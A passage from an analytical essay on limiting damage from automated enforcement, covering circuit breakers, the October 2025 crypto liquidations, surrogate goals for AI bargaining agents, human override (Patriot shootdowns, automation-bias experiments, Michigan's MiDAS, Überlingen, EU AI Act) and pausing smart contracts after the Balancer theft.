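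Changing who decides on penalties may help. A later experiment, reported in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), compared fines that individuals imposed with fines that needed a majority vote. Voting led to more cooperation and higher average earnings, whether or not the records contained errors. The subjects in all these experiments played for modest sums, and a state or company that is wrongly penalized may react very differently from a student who loses a few points.

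### Trading halts

Stock markets have tried automatic waits on a much larger scale with circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move too far or too fast. They give investors time to find out whether a fall reflects real news, and interrupt trading programs that are reacting only to one another.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9%, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. The recovery began after a five-second automatic pause in trading of the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. That was too short for an inquiry, but long enough for new buy orders to arrive. In the waiting formula, *λ* can be very high when thousands of traders can see that a price is absurd. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway.

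American regulators responded by adding pauses for individual shares. At first, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average price and lead to a pause only if the price stays at the edge of the band. Bands are gentler because trading can continue inside them.

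China had a much worse experience with a rule it introduced at the start of January 2016. The rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then withdrew it.

Economists call the likely problem the magnet effect. An investor who needs cash by the evening can normally wait to see whether prices recover. If the market may close at a 7% fall, she has a reason to sell when it is down 5%, and her sale pushes the price closer to the limit. China's first pause was meant to give people time to think. But the second threshold was only two percentage points lower, so investors had a reason to sell quickly, knowing that a small further fall would lock them in until the next day.

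Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the selling the rule caused. Most studies of circuit breakers have the same problem, because halts happen only on bad days and comparing those days with ordinary ones proves little. A better test would compare trading just before a limit is reached with trading after an equally steep fall in a market where no limit was near.

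Other commitment devices could have the same effect. If a company knows that an enforcement program will freeze its accounts once its debts pass a certain level, it may move its money just before they do. A short freeze that still allows ordinary payments gives the company less reason to move its money than a long, total freeze.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Crypto exchanges have much weaker safeguards. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* observes that traditional markets built circuit breakers and other protections after their own flash crashes, while crypto exchanges widely offer high leverage and follow inconsistent practices.

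Much of their business is in perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date. A trader puts down collateral and takes a position many times larger. If the bet goes badly, the exchange's program liquidates the position, closing it automatically to keep the losses from exceeding the collateral. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) gives the example of a trader who puts down $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. The program closes the position after a 9% fall, when $100 of the collateral is left. If the price falls by 12% before the program can close the position, the loss is $1,200 and someone else has to cover the missing $200.

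When such shortfalls exceed what the exchange's insurance fund can cover, a second program closes the positions of traders on the winning side, who give up part of their gains to cover the shortfall. This process, called auto-deleveraging, is irreversible. The affected traders have broken no rule, although they accepted the possibility by using the exchange.

On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and crypto prices collapsed. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

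A misleading price triggered some liquidations. Customers of Binance, the largest exchange, had used USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, as collateral. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* explains that Binance valued the token from trades on its own exchange, where buyers had almost vanished. The token's price there fell far below its value elsewhere, so the program treated thousands of accounts as short of collateral and began selling their assets. Binance also restricted automated access to its systems, which prevented some traders from canceling orders or adding collateral.

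Binance acknowledged "technical issues" and paid about $283 million in compensation. Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that Binance then promised another $300 million to customers and $100 million in loans to institutions. Binance denied that the token's fall had caused the crash, and ForkLog cites an analyst who pointed out that the token lost its value after the general collapse. Even if the crash began elsewhere, a false price can still wipe out sound accounts.

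According to The Defiant, Binance compensated customers for a 40-minute period. A rule that delayed liquidation while Binance's price differed from those on other exchanges could have protected these customers. But it would also have increased losses on accounts that really were running out of money, since prices were moving by several per cent within minutes.

The usual argument against waiting in crypto is that debtors can disappear. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that where traders hold their own assets, an exchange often cannot recover money from them later, so it must use an automatic rule to cover shortfalls when they occur. A traditional clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, can take longer because it knows its members and can take them to court. In the waiting formula, *c* is therefore high for the crypto exchange.

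Even if an exchange cannot wait, it can try to take no more from winning traders than it needs. Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its transactions, used auto-deleveraging more than 40 times in about ten minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the value of the positions it closed that day at $2.05 billion and describes several separate waves within five minutes. Chitra estimates that winning traders lost between $45 million and $51.7 million more profit than was needed to cover the shortfall. Chitra works for Gauntlet, a commercial firm, and the estimate depends on his choice of benchmark, but it is plausible that Hyperliquid took too much, because a program that closes whole positions in a hurry can easily overshoot. A program that closes part of a position and then recalculates can stop once it has covered the shortfall.

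The same approach would help the losing traders. In Chitra's example, the exchange could act after a 7% fall, when the trader has $300 left and a position worth $9,300. Selling $3,300 of it leaves a position of $6,000, which could survive a further 5% fall. If the 7% fall turns out to come from a false price, the trader has lost about a third of the position instead of all of it. But the exchange would intervene more often, including in small falls that would have reversed anyway.

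Forced sales during the crash set off only a weak chain reaction, at least on Hyperliquid, although the crash looked like a cascade. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimated from the exchange's public records that each $100 of forced sales led directly to only about $10 to $20 more. With later rounds included, total forced selling was about 14% more than the initial amount. A cascade sustains itself only if each $100 of sales triggers at least another $100.

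The selling was also fast, with 88% of it in the first half hour. An internal fund absorbed 63% of the positions the program was closing, so those sales never reached the market. In the worst minute, traders lost control of $641 million of positions, and the fund absorbed $576 million of them. The fund slowed the selling even though trading never stopped. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a fund would have had a stronger chain reaction.

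These results come from one event on one exchange, in a preprint by a single author. Prices on different exchanges move together, so sales on Hyperliquid may have triggered liquidations elsewhere that do not appear in its records. Still, the results suggest that a trading halt would have done less than one might expect, because most of the selling came almost at once from an outside shock. Lower leverage and a larger fund would have reduced the damage before anyone could decide whether to halt.

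Perpetual futures are spreading to the United States with government support. In Reuters' *Trump administration's embrace of "perp" futures sets off risk alarms* (2026), executives at established exchanges and other market participants warned of serious new risks to US derivatives markets. The exchanges have a commercial reason to dislike a competing product. A regulator could require the safeguards that were missing in 2025.

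### Replacing a destructive threat with a harmless one

Caps and halts reduce the harm from a penalty, but they can weaken the threat. Some game theorists are looking for ways to reduce the harm without changing either side's bargaining position.

One proposal is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an idea that *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) traces to a 2017 essay by Tobias Baumann. The paper describes an agent that looks after an asset for its owner. Someone called Alice might threaten to do something harmful unless the agent hands the asset over. The owner therefore chooses a harmless action in advance and instructs the agent to treat a threat of that action exactly as it would treat the original threat. Alice can now get the same result by threatening the harmless action. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, the owner suffers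 no real damage.

Suppose the asset is worth 40, and Alice threatens to destroy a warehouse worth 100 to the owner. Carrying out the threat would cost her 5. The owner's surrogate is a worthless digital token that would cost Alice 4 to destroy.

| Outcome | Owner's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hands over the asset | −40 | 40 |
| Agent refuses, Alice destroys the warehouse | −100 | −5 |
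| Agent refuses, Alice destroys the token | 0 | −4 |

If the agent gives in eight times out of ten, the owner loses 52 on average under the original threat and Alice gains 31. With the token, the owner loses 32 and Alice gains 31.2. The owner loses 20 less, and Alice's slightly larger gain gives her a reason to accept the substitution. If an automatic system carries out the threat by mistake, it destroys a token instead of a warehouse.

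The agent must be as likely to give in to a threat against the token as to one against the warehouse. If it hands over the asset less often when the token is at risk, Alice will go back to threatening the warehouse. Alice must also believe, as the paper emphasises, that the agent will treat the token as if it were worth 100. Unlike a commitment never to give in to threats, a surrogate goal does not harm Alice, and the owner does not have to work out who has the stronger bargaining position.

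A surrogate creates risks for the owner. Alice may be too careless or incompetent to notice it, and may threaten the warehouse anyway. In that case the owner gains nothing, and may end up worse off if the instructions have changed how the agent responds to ordinary threats. A token may also be easier to attack than a warehouse. Someone who could never have destroyed the warehouse might now extort the asset by threatening the token, so the agent should respond only to people who could have carried out the original threat.

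Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines a safe one as a change to the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with, so nobody has to predict how the original negotiation would have ended.

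The paper studies players who act through computer programs and proposes a method called renegotiation. The programs first work out what they would do by default. If the result would be needlessly bad for both sides, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. In Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems whose different ideas of fairness lead them to war, such programs could detect that they were about to fight and settle for a less harmful form of disagreement.

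The substitute must not be so mild that it encourages aggressive demands. Suppose an agent can have 40 for certain, or demand 60 with an even chance that the other side gives way. If a failed demand leads to a fight in which each side loses 50, demanding 60 is worth 5 on average, so the agent takes the 40. If the programs replace the fight with a contest in which each side loses 5, the demand is worth 27.5 and the agent still takes the 40. But if they replace it with an equal split of 50 each, the demand is worth 55, so the agent does better by making it. The guarantee compares outcomes for the same starting programs, so it doesn't protect against the possibility that people might choose more aggressive programs because conflict has become less harmful.

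Oesterheld and Conitzer's proofs also depend on assumptions about the delegates who play on each side's behalf. Removing an option that is always worse than another must not change how the delegates play. They must also play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. A simple program can be designed to satisfy both assumptions, but a language model may not satisfy them, because it has learned from human writing in which burning a warehouse and deleting a token are very different acts.

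Work on language-model agents tries to make them treat the two threats alike, and experiments can test whether a particular model does. There is no field evidence that surrogate goals have ever made a real threat less destructive. To gather it, an owner would have to publish the arrangement and wait for a threat, and a successful deployment might attract threats from people who would otherwise have left the owner alone.

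## Human override before and during enforcement

Caps, waits and harmless substitutes limit the damage from a mistaken penalty, while a human override can prevent the penalty. In the deterrence model, a threat can still deter people when someone can override it, as long as that person lets off few real violators. But people who supervise machines often struggle to tell false triggers from real ones, particularly when they have little time and only the information the machine gives them.

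### Approval, veto and shutdown

The phrase "human in the loop" covers three different arrangements. Under an *approval* rule, the system proposes a penalty and cannot impose it until a person agrees. Under a *veto* rule, the system announces a penalty and imposes it unless a person stops it in time. With only a *shutdown* switch, such as an emergency pause in a smart contract, a person can turn off the whole system but cannot block an individual mistaken penalty.

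| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time to decide | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | One case and the evidence for it | Until the chance to act has passed | No penalty |
| Veto | One pending penalty and a deadline | Anything from seconds to days | The penalty goes ahead |
| Shutdown | The system's general behaviour, often after the first mistakes | No deadline, but the damage grows | Penalties continue |

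The default outcome matters because reviewers sometimes miss alarms. Suppose a device raises 100 alarms, of which 20 are false. The reviewer responds to 60% of the alarms in time and judges 90% of those correctly.

| Arrangement | False alarms that lead to a penalty | Real violations that go unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1.2 | 36.8 |
| Veto | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| Either one, if the reviewer always responds in time | 2 | 8 |

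Under the approval rule, 46% of violators escape the penalty, compared with 6% under the veto rule. In the earlier example of a violation that brings in 30, a penalty of 100 would deter under both rules, but a penalty of 35 would deter only under the veto. A designer who mainly wants to be believed will therefore prefer a veto, and one who mainly fears misfires will prefer approval. If the reviewer always responds in time, the two rules give the same result, and even a penalty of 35 deters under both.

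The value of a shutdown switch depends on how soon somebody notices a fault. If a faulty program fines ten innocent people an hour and its operator takes three hours to notice, the program will have fined 30 innocent people before the operator uses the switch.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American commanders tried all three arrangements within about a month with Patriot, a system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can also abort the missile in flight.

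Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders might accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft flew, and the original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army's attitude changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the mode seemed to work well against Iraqi missiles.

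In the first accident of 2003, Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew was allowed to fire at such missiles in self-defence. They had, by the usual account, about a minute to intervene, and they trusted the system's classification. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the accidents, described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

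The crew also had little to check the machine against. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and that communication links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded the officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the sky.

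Even a very accurate system would have raised many false alarms relative to real ones in these conditions. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot faced nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

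After the Tornado was lost, commanders put the launchers on standby. The Patriot system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire, which gave the officers a chance to check again before firing. Then radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the system was still in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead. The two accidents killed three aircrew.

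The standby order had worked as a shutdown switch, and the danger came from switching the launchers back on. A paused commitment device poses the same risk if it still holds an old trigger when it restarts. The device would be safer if it discarded pending triggers or required approval for its first action after a pause.

The Air Force then required Patriot units to get specific permission before firing, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, but no more came, so nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened the defence against them.

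The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. In the other nine, Patriot engaged every missile that threatened a defended area, and none caused damage or loss of life. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success but recommended giving operators more control. Hawley reports that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not make training much longer. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever formal powers the crew has.

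### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* when they reject its good advice. Automation bias can lead a human reviewer to allow mistaken enforcement, while algorithm aversion can lead them to override enforcement against a real violator.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task similar to the Patriot crew's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source was described as thoroughly tested.

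Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. A short introduction to AI could therefore make a supervisor more inclined to defer to it, while practice at the task might make deference less likely. However, these are differences between people, and Horowitz and Kahn did not test whether training changed anyone's behaviour.

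Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

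Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets also knew more about AI and did much better in the practice rounds. They took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The statistical comparison adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but not for every other way that people who choose a military academy differ from the public.

Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence that an override would greatly weaken deterrence. The number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which people's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

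Kahn and colleagues cite a real case of aversion, in which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

The experiments also could not test failure to respond, the error that matters most under a veto rule, because participants had to answer in every round. A Patriot operator who has watched a screen for hours without incident might let a mistake through by not responding.

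Better AI may make supervisors less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from over-relying on a machine when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an AI monitor makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and its supervisor catches seven. A newer monitor makes only two, but the supervisor trusts it more and catches one in five. The new monitor is still an improvement, because uncorrected mistakes fall from 3 to 1.6 per 100 cases. But the supervisor now catches 0.4 mistakes per 100 cases instead of 7, and a designer who assumed the old catch rate of 70% would expect only 0.6 uncorrected mistakes.

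### Oversight in courts and police work

Governments often require human oversight of their algorithms without evidence that it works. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, official guidelines and related documents. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed officials' discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

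An official can easily satisfy a rule against fully automated decisions by signing whatever the computer produces. Real discretion has problems too. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial-recognition system thought the matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled algorithms, largely to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

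The judges could make the outcome harsher as well as milder. A commitment device can avoid part of this problem with a one-way override that lets a person stop a penalty but never start or increase one. That person could still show favouritism by stopping penalties for some violators and not others.

Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by an algorithm that helps decide which families to investigate. But he argues that most research shows that people do this poorly, and that oversight rules can shift blame from those who chose a faulty system to the employee who supervises it. The F-18 case partly supports his point about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had failed to abort the missile. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

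Green would have agencies justify an algorithm publicly before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight improves decisions, instead of relying on individual supervisors. An agency could meet this requirement by giving supervisors a mix of true and false alarms and counting how many of each they stop.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan provides a rare comparison between automated penalties with and without human involvement. Its unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. According to Government Technology, MiDAS decided cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. Staff had some involvement in other cases it flagged.

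Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases, and that a state review of some of them found 93% of the accusations wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact counts. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for the cases with staff involvement, about half of which the agency had reviewed by then.

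| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Accusations reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The gap is large, but the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. Staff may have handled cases with stronger evidence, for example because the accused person had answered the agency's questions. The half of the staff cases still awaiting review may also have differed from the half already reviewed. The agency was also checking its own work. A fair test would assign similar cases at random either to the computer alone or to the computer and a trained reviewer, and have an outsider check both sets.

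A designer also needs to know how many real frauds the staff let go. These figures show only how many accusations were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate *r* in the deterrence model.

Even with staff involved, nearly half of the reviewed accusations were wrong. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged the person's wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $650 a week for ten weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining three weeks of the quarter. The average is $500 a week, so an honest claimant appears to have earned wages while unemployed. Anyone who checks the accusation against the same average will approve it. If the agency had dropped all the cases with this fault, the reversal rate among the rest would have been about 20%.

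Unlike the Patriot crew, the agency had enough time to review each case. MiDAS flagged about 80 cases a day, so about seven full-time employees could have reviewed them all at half an hour each. The agency ended automatic decisions in August 2015 and left fraud findings to trained staff.

### When the victim has to ask for help

Some systems impose the penalty first and give the accused a right to human review afterwards. Green objects that this puts the burden of seeking a review on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to request one. Even a successful request can take so long that the damage is done.

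According to the University of Michigan (2024), about 40,000 Michigan claimants were wrongly accused and lost their benefits. A $20 million settlement came nearly nine years later. It gave the claimants it covered more than the agency had wrongly demanded, but a late refund does little for someone who needed the money to pay rent.

The number of appeals may also understate the number of wrongful accusations. Suppose 20% of wrongly accused people appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed. The review then corrects only 18% of the mistakes. If 93% of all accusations were false, an agency that counted only successful appeals would conclude that about 17% were.

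A commitment device can put this burden on the enforcer instead. For example, it could freeze a deposit when an alarm goes off and release it after a week unless a reviewer confirms the violation. An innocent party then gets the money back without doing anything. The enforcer must pay for enough reviewers, because a violator may escape if their case isn't reviewed in time.

### The Überlingen collision

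Human instructions can also defeat an automatic system that is working correctly. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators.

Both planes carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and directs the pilots to avoid them. When two planes with TCAS approach each other, their devices coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent. That night the Russian crew's TCAS commanded a climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend. In the BFU reconstruction, one crew member says, "It says climb", and another says that the controller "is guiding us down".

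The Russian crew kept descending while the DHL crew also descended, following their own TCAS command. SKYbrary's *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* recounts that the controller then told the Russians to descend faster. They acknowledged this without mentioning their conflicting TCAS command to climb. Eight seconds before the collision, their TCAS issued a command to climb more steeply.

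The controller gave orders without knowing TCAS's instructions to either crew. The BFU concluded, in a passage quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, that the planes would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. But the rules were unclear about whether crews should follow TCAS over the controller. One manual forbade manoeuvres against TCAS, while the guide for pilots described the device as a "back-up" to air traffic control. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also found international regulations ambiguous, and that the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide received the widest criticism.

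The BFU recommended requiring all pilots to follow a TCAS command immediately and then report it to the controller. Consulting the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision, and the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply.

A clear rule does not guarantee that people will follow it. In 2011, the crew of a small jet over Switzerland followed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision avoidance system, TCAS, was directing them to climb. This was contrary to their company's procedures. SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011* puts the vertical distance between their plane and an airliner at 50 feet. Both pilots were experienced managers at their airline, and investigators found no explanation for what they did.

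### When a person should give way to the machine

An override adds little when a misfire does little harm. A false warning from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, usually leads to an unnecessary climb or descent, while ignoring a true warning can kill everyone aboard. A Patriot missile fired in error can kill a friendly aircrew, so human review is much more valuable there.

Pilots have more reason to obey TCAS because it coordinates the manoeuvres of both aircraft. Suppose two countries' border systems respond to an alarm by sending one patrol north and the other south to keep them apart. An officer who overrides one system, perhaps with good intentions, may cause the clash that both were built to prevent. If people need to intervene in such a system, they should be able to do so only by changing both sides' actions together.

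Too many decisions arriving too quickly can also overwhelm a supervisor. Although Hawley criticises the Patriot missile defence system, he accepts that people may be unable to control its response to each missile in a large attack. They can still decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and where it may fire.

These arguments apply to automation when false alarms do little harm or the response must be immediate. They rarely apply to fines and seized deposits, which can wait. They don't support automatic nuclear retaliation either, because a state whose forces would survive an attack can also wait.

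### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

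The Act does not cover purely military systems, so it would not apply to a Patriot system in Europe. But the experience of Patriot crews shows how a system could provide most of the powers in Article 14 and still fail. The crews could halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight, but they had no reliable way to find out that the machine was wrong. Article 14 does not set a minimum time for a decision or a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. A regulator could use the word "effectively" to demand evidence on both, which would bring the law close to what Green proposes.

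The West Point results partly support the requirement to stay alert to automation bias, though nobody has shown that awareness alone made the difference. In Michigan, a warning about bias would not have helped staff who could see only an average wage. Article 14 would help more in such a case if regulators read the duty to understand a system's limits as including access to the original weekly records.

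The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Official guidance, which Green quotes, requires human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". Under such a rule without that guidance, a Michigan staff member's signature might have been enough to exempt an accusation, even though nearly half of the reviewed accusations involving staff were wrong.

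### Conditions for a useful override

People who can override enforcement need enough time to examine the case. The reviewers in Michigan who reopened old cases found more than 20,000 false accusations, and they did not face the deadline that a missile imposes. Freezing a deposit or delaying a penalty can give reviewers that time.

That time is useful only if the reviewer has independent information. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer could weigh the satellite warning against the lack of radar confirmation. The Russian crew at Überlingen also had two sources, but followed the controller even though the collision-avoidance device had better information about what the other plane would do. Reviewers therefore need to know beforehand which source is better for each kind of decision.

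Authority means that the person who sees the problem can stop the penalty without first persuading a superior. A system can provide this by requiring two people to approve a severe penalty but letting either one halt it. Patriot operators and American judges already had the power to overrule their machines, so authority does little unless the people who hold it can recognise a mistake.

Training can improve that ability if it includes false alarms. Hawley criticises the Army for preparing Patriot crews with "rote drills" and recommends difficult cases that teach operators when to trust the system. Inserting occasional false alarms into routine work could serve the same purpose and keep supervisors alert, as long as these tests cannot trigger a real penalty.

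Finally, the person must be able to stop a penalty in good faith without being punished for it. Suppose a supervisor would suffer a personal loss of *B* for stopping a justified penalty and *A* for allowing a false one. A supervisor who thinks only of this will intervene when the chance that the alarm is false exceeds

*B* / (*A* + *B*).

If the employer punishes wrongly stopping a penalty four times as heavily as wrongly letting one proceed, the supervisor will step in only when the alarm is at least 80% likely to be false. With equal punishments, the threshold falls to 50%. None of the experiments here varied these incentives, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. An organisation that wants its threats to look firm has a reason to punish supervisors who stop them, and outsiders who know only that an override exists will not know how heavily supervisors are punished for using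 it.

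## Pausing and reversing self-executing contracts

Developers of smart contracts originally intended that nobody, including themselves, could stop a program after they published it. But thieves kept finding mistakes in the code, so many developers now keep a way to intervene. People have therefore gained more experience overriding smart contracts than any other kind of commitment designed to run without intervention.

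Most of the cases are thefts, in which the program pays someone its developers never meant to pay. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 exploits and financial collapses from 2016 to 2026 and found that someone used an emergency power in 130 of them.

### Five ways to intervene

On most large blockchains, operators called validators check each transaction and add it to the ledger. Someone who wants to intervene can act on the contract, on a particular address or on the ledger itself.

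A *pause function* is a switch inside the contract that the program checks before each transfer. If the switch is on, the program blocks the transfer. The developer has to include the switch from the start and decide who may use it. The lending service Liqwid gave its core team a "kill switch" that needs only one signature and should halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes if a price feed fails.

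A *committee* shares such a power among several people, each with a separate cryptographic key. The contract executes a command only when enough of them have signed it, for example nine of twelve.

A *time lock* makes an approved change wait for a fixed period before it takes effect. During the wait, anyone can read the pending change. Users who dislike it can withdraw their money, and a committee may be able to cancel the change.

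In a *freeze*, validators refuse to process transactions from a suspect address. A company that issues a token can do something similar through the token's contract, whatever network the token uses.

The most drastic tool is to rewrite the ledger. Validators install new software that moves money from a thief's address to one where the victims can reclaim it. Anyone who rejects the new software can carry on with the old ledger, so the network may split in two. Ethereum split this way in 2016, after a thief exploited The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. Most of the community adopted the new software, and the dissenters kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

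### The Balancer theft of November 2025

Balancer is an exchange made of smart contracts, where people trade against shared pools of tokens. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security firm, dates the start of an attack on it to about 07:40 UTC on 3 November. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, trace the attack to tiny rounding errors in the pools' arithmetic. The attacker chained trades together until the errors pushed down the price of a pool's own token, then profited from the false price. By their count, the attacker took $128.64 million from six networks in under half an hour.

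Balancer could stop the attack in its newer pools but not in the older ones. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, emergency controls had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later they had paused every newer pool that could be paused. The older pools also had a pause function, but Balancer had set it to expire so that the pools would eventually become immutable. It had expired, but the pools still held millions of dollars.

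Other organisations that held or handled the stolen tokens tried different tools against the same attack, and Elem and Talmon's account allows a rough comparison of how the tools worked.

| Who acted | What they did | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer | Paused its newer pools | About 20 minutes after the first alert | Contained the loss in those pools |
| Sonic Labs | Froze the suspect addresses | Within two hours | 78.5% of the money escaped |
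| StakeWise's committee | Destroyed stolen tokens and issued new ones | The same month | Recovered $20.7 million |
| Gnosis Chain | Blocked withdrawals, then rewrote its ledger | About 30 days for the rewriting | Recovered $9.4 million |

The freeze on Sonic failed because it blocked only transfers that came directly from the frozen addresses. The thief had signed a permission that let a second address collect the money, and the freeze did not check for such permissions. A designer who adds a freeze needs to list every way money can leave an account.

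StakeWise had more control because its own contracts had created the tokens. A group of seven stakeholders, of which the core team was only one, could destroy tokens in the thief's account and issue replacements. Afterwards, the team started a vote to give up this power.

The speed of the theft is a strong argument for automatic pauses, because a committee that needs an hour to gather signatures would have been too late to stop it. A mistaken pause also usually costs much less than a missed attack. If a mistaken pause costs users $100,000 in lost business and a missed attack costs $100 million, an automatic pause is worth having as long as more than about one alarm in a thousand is real.

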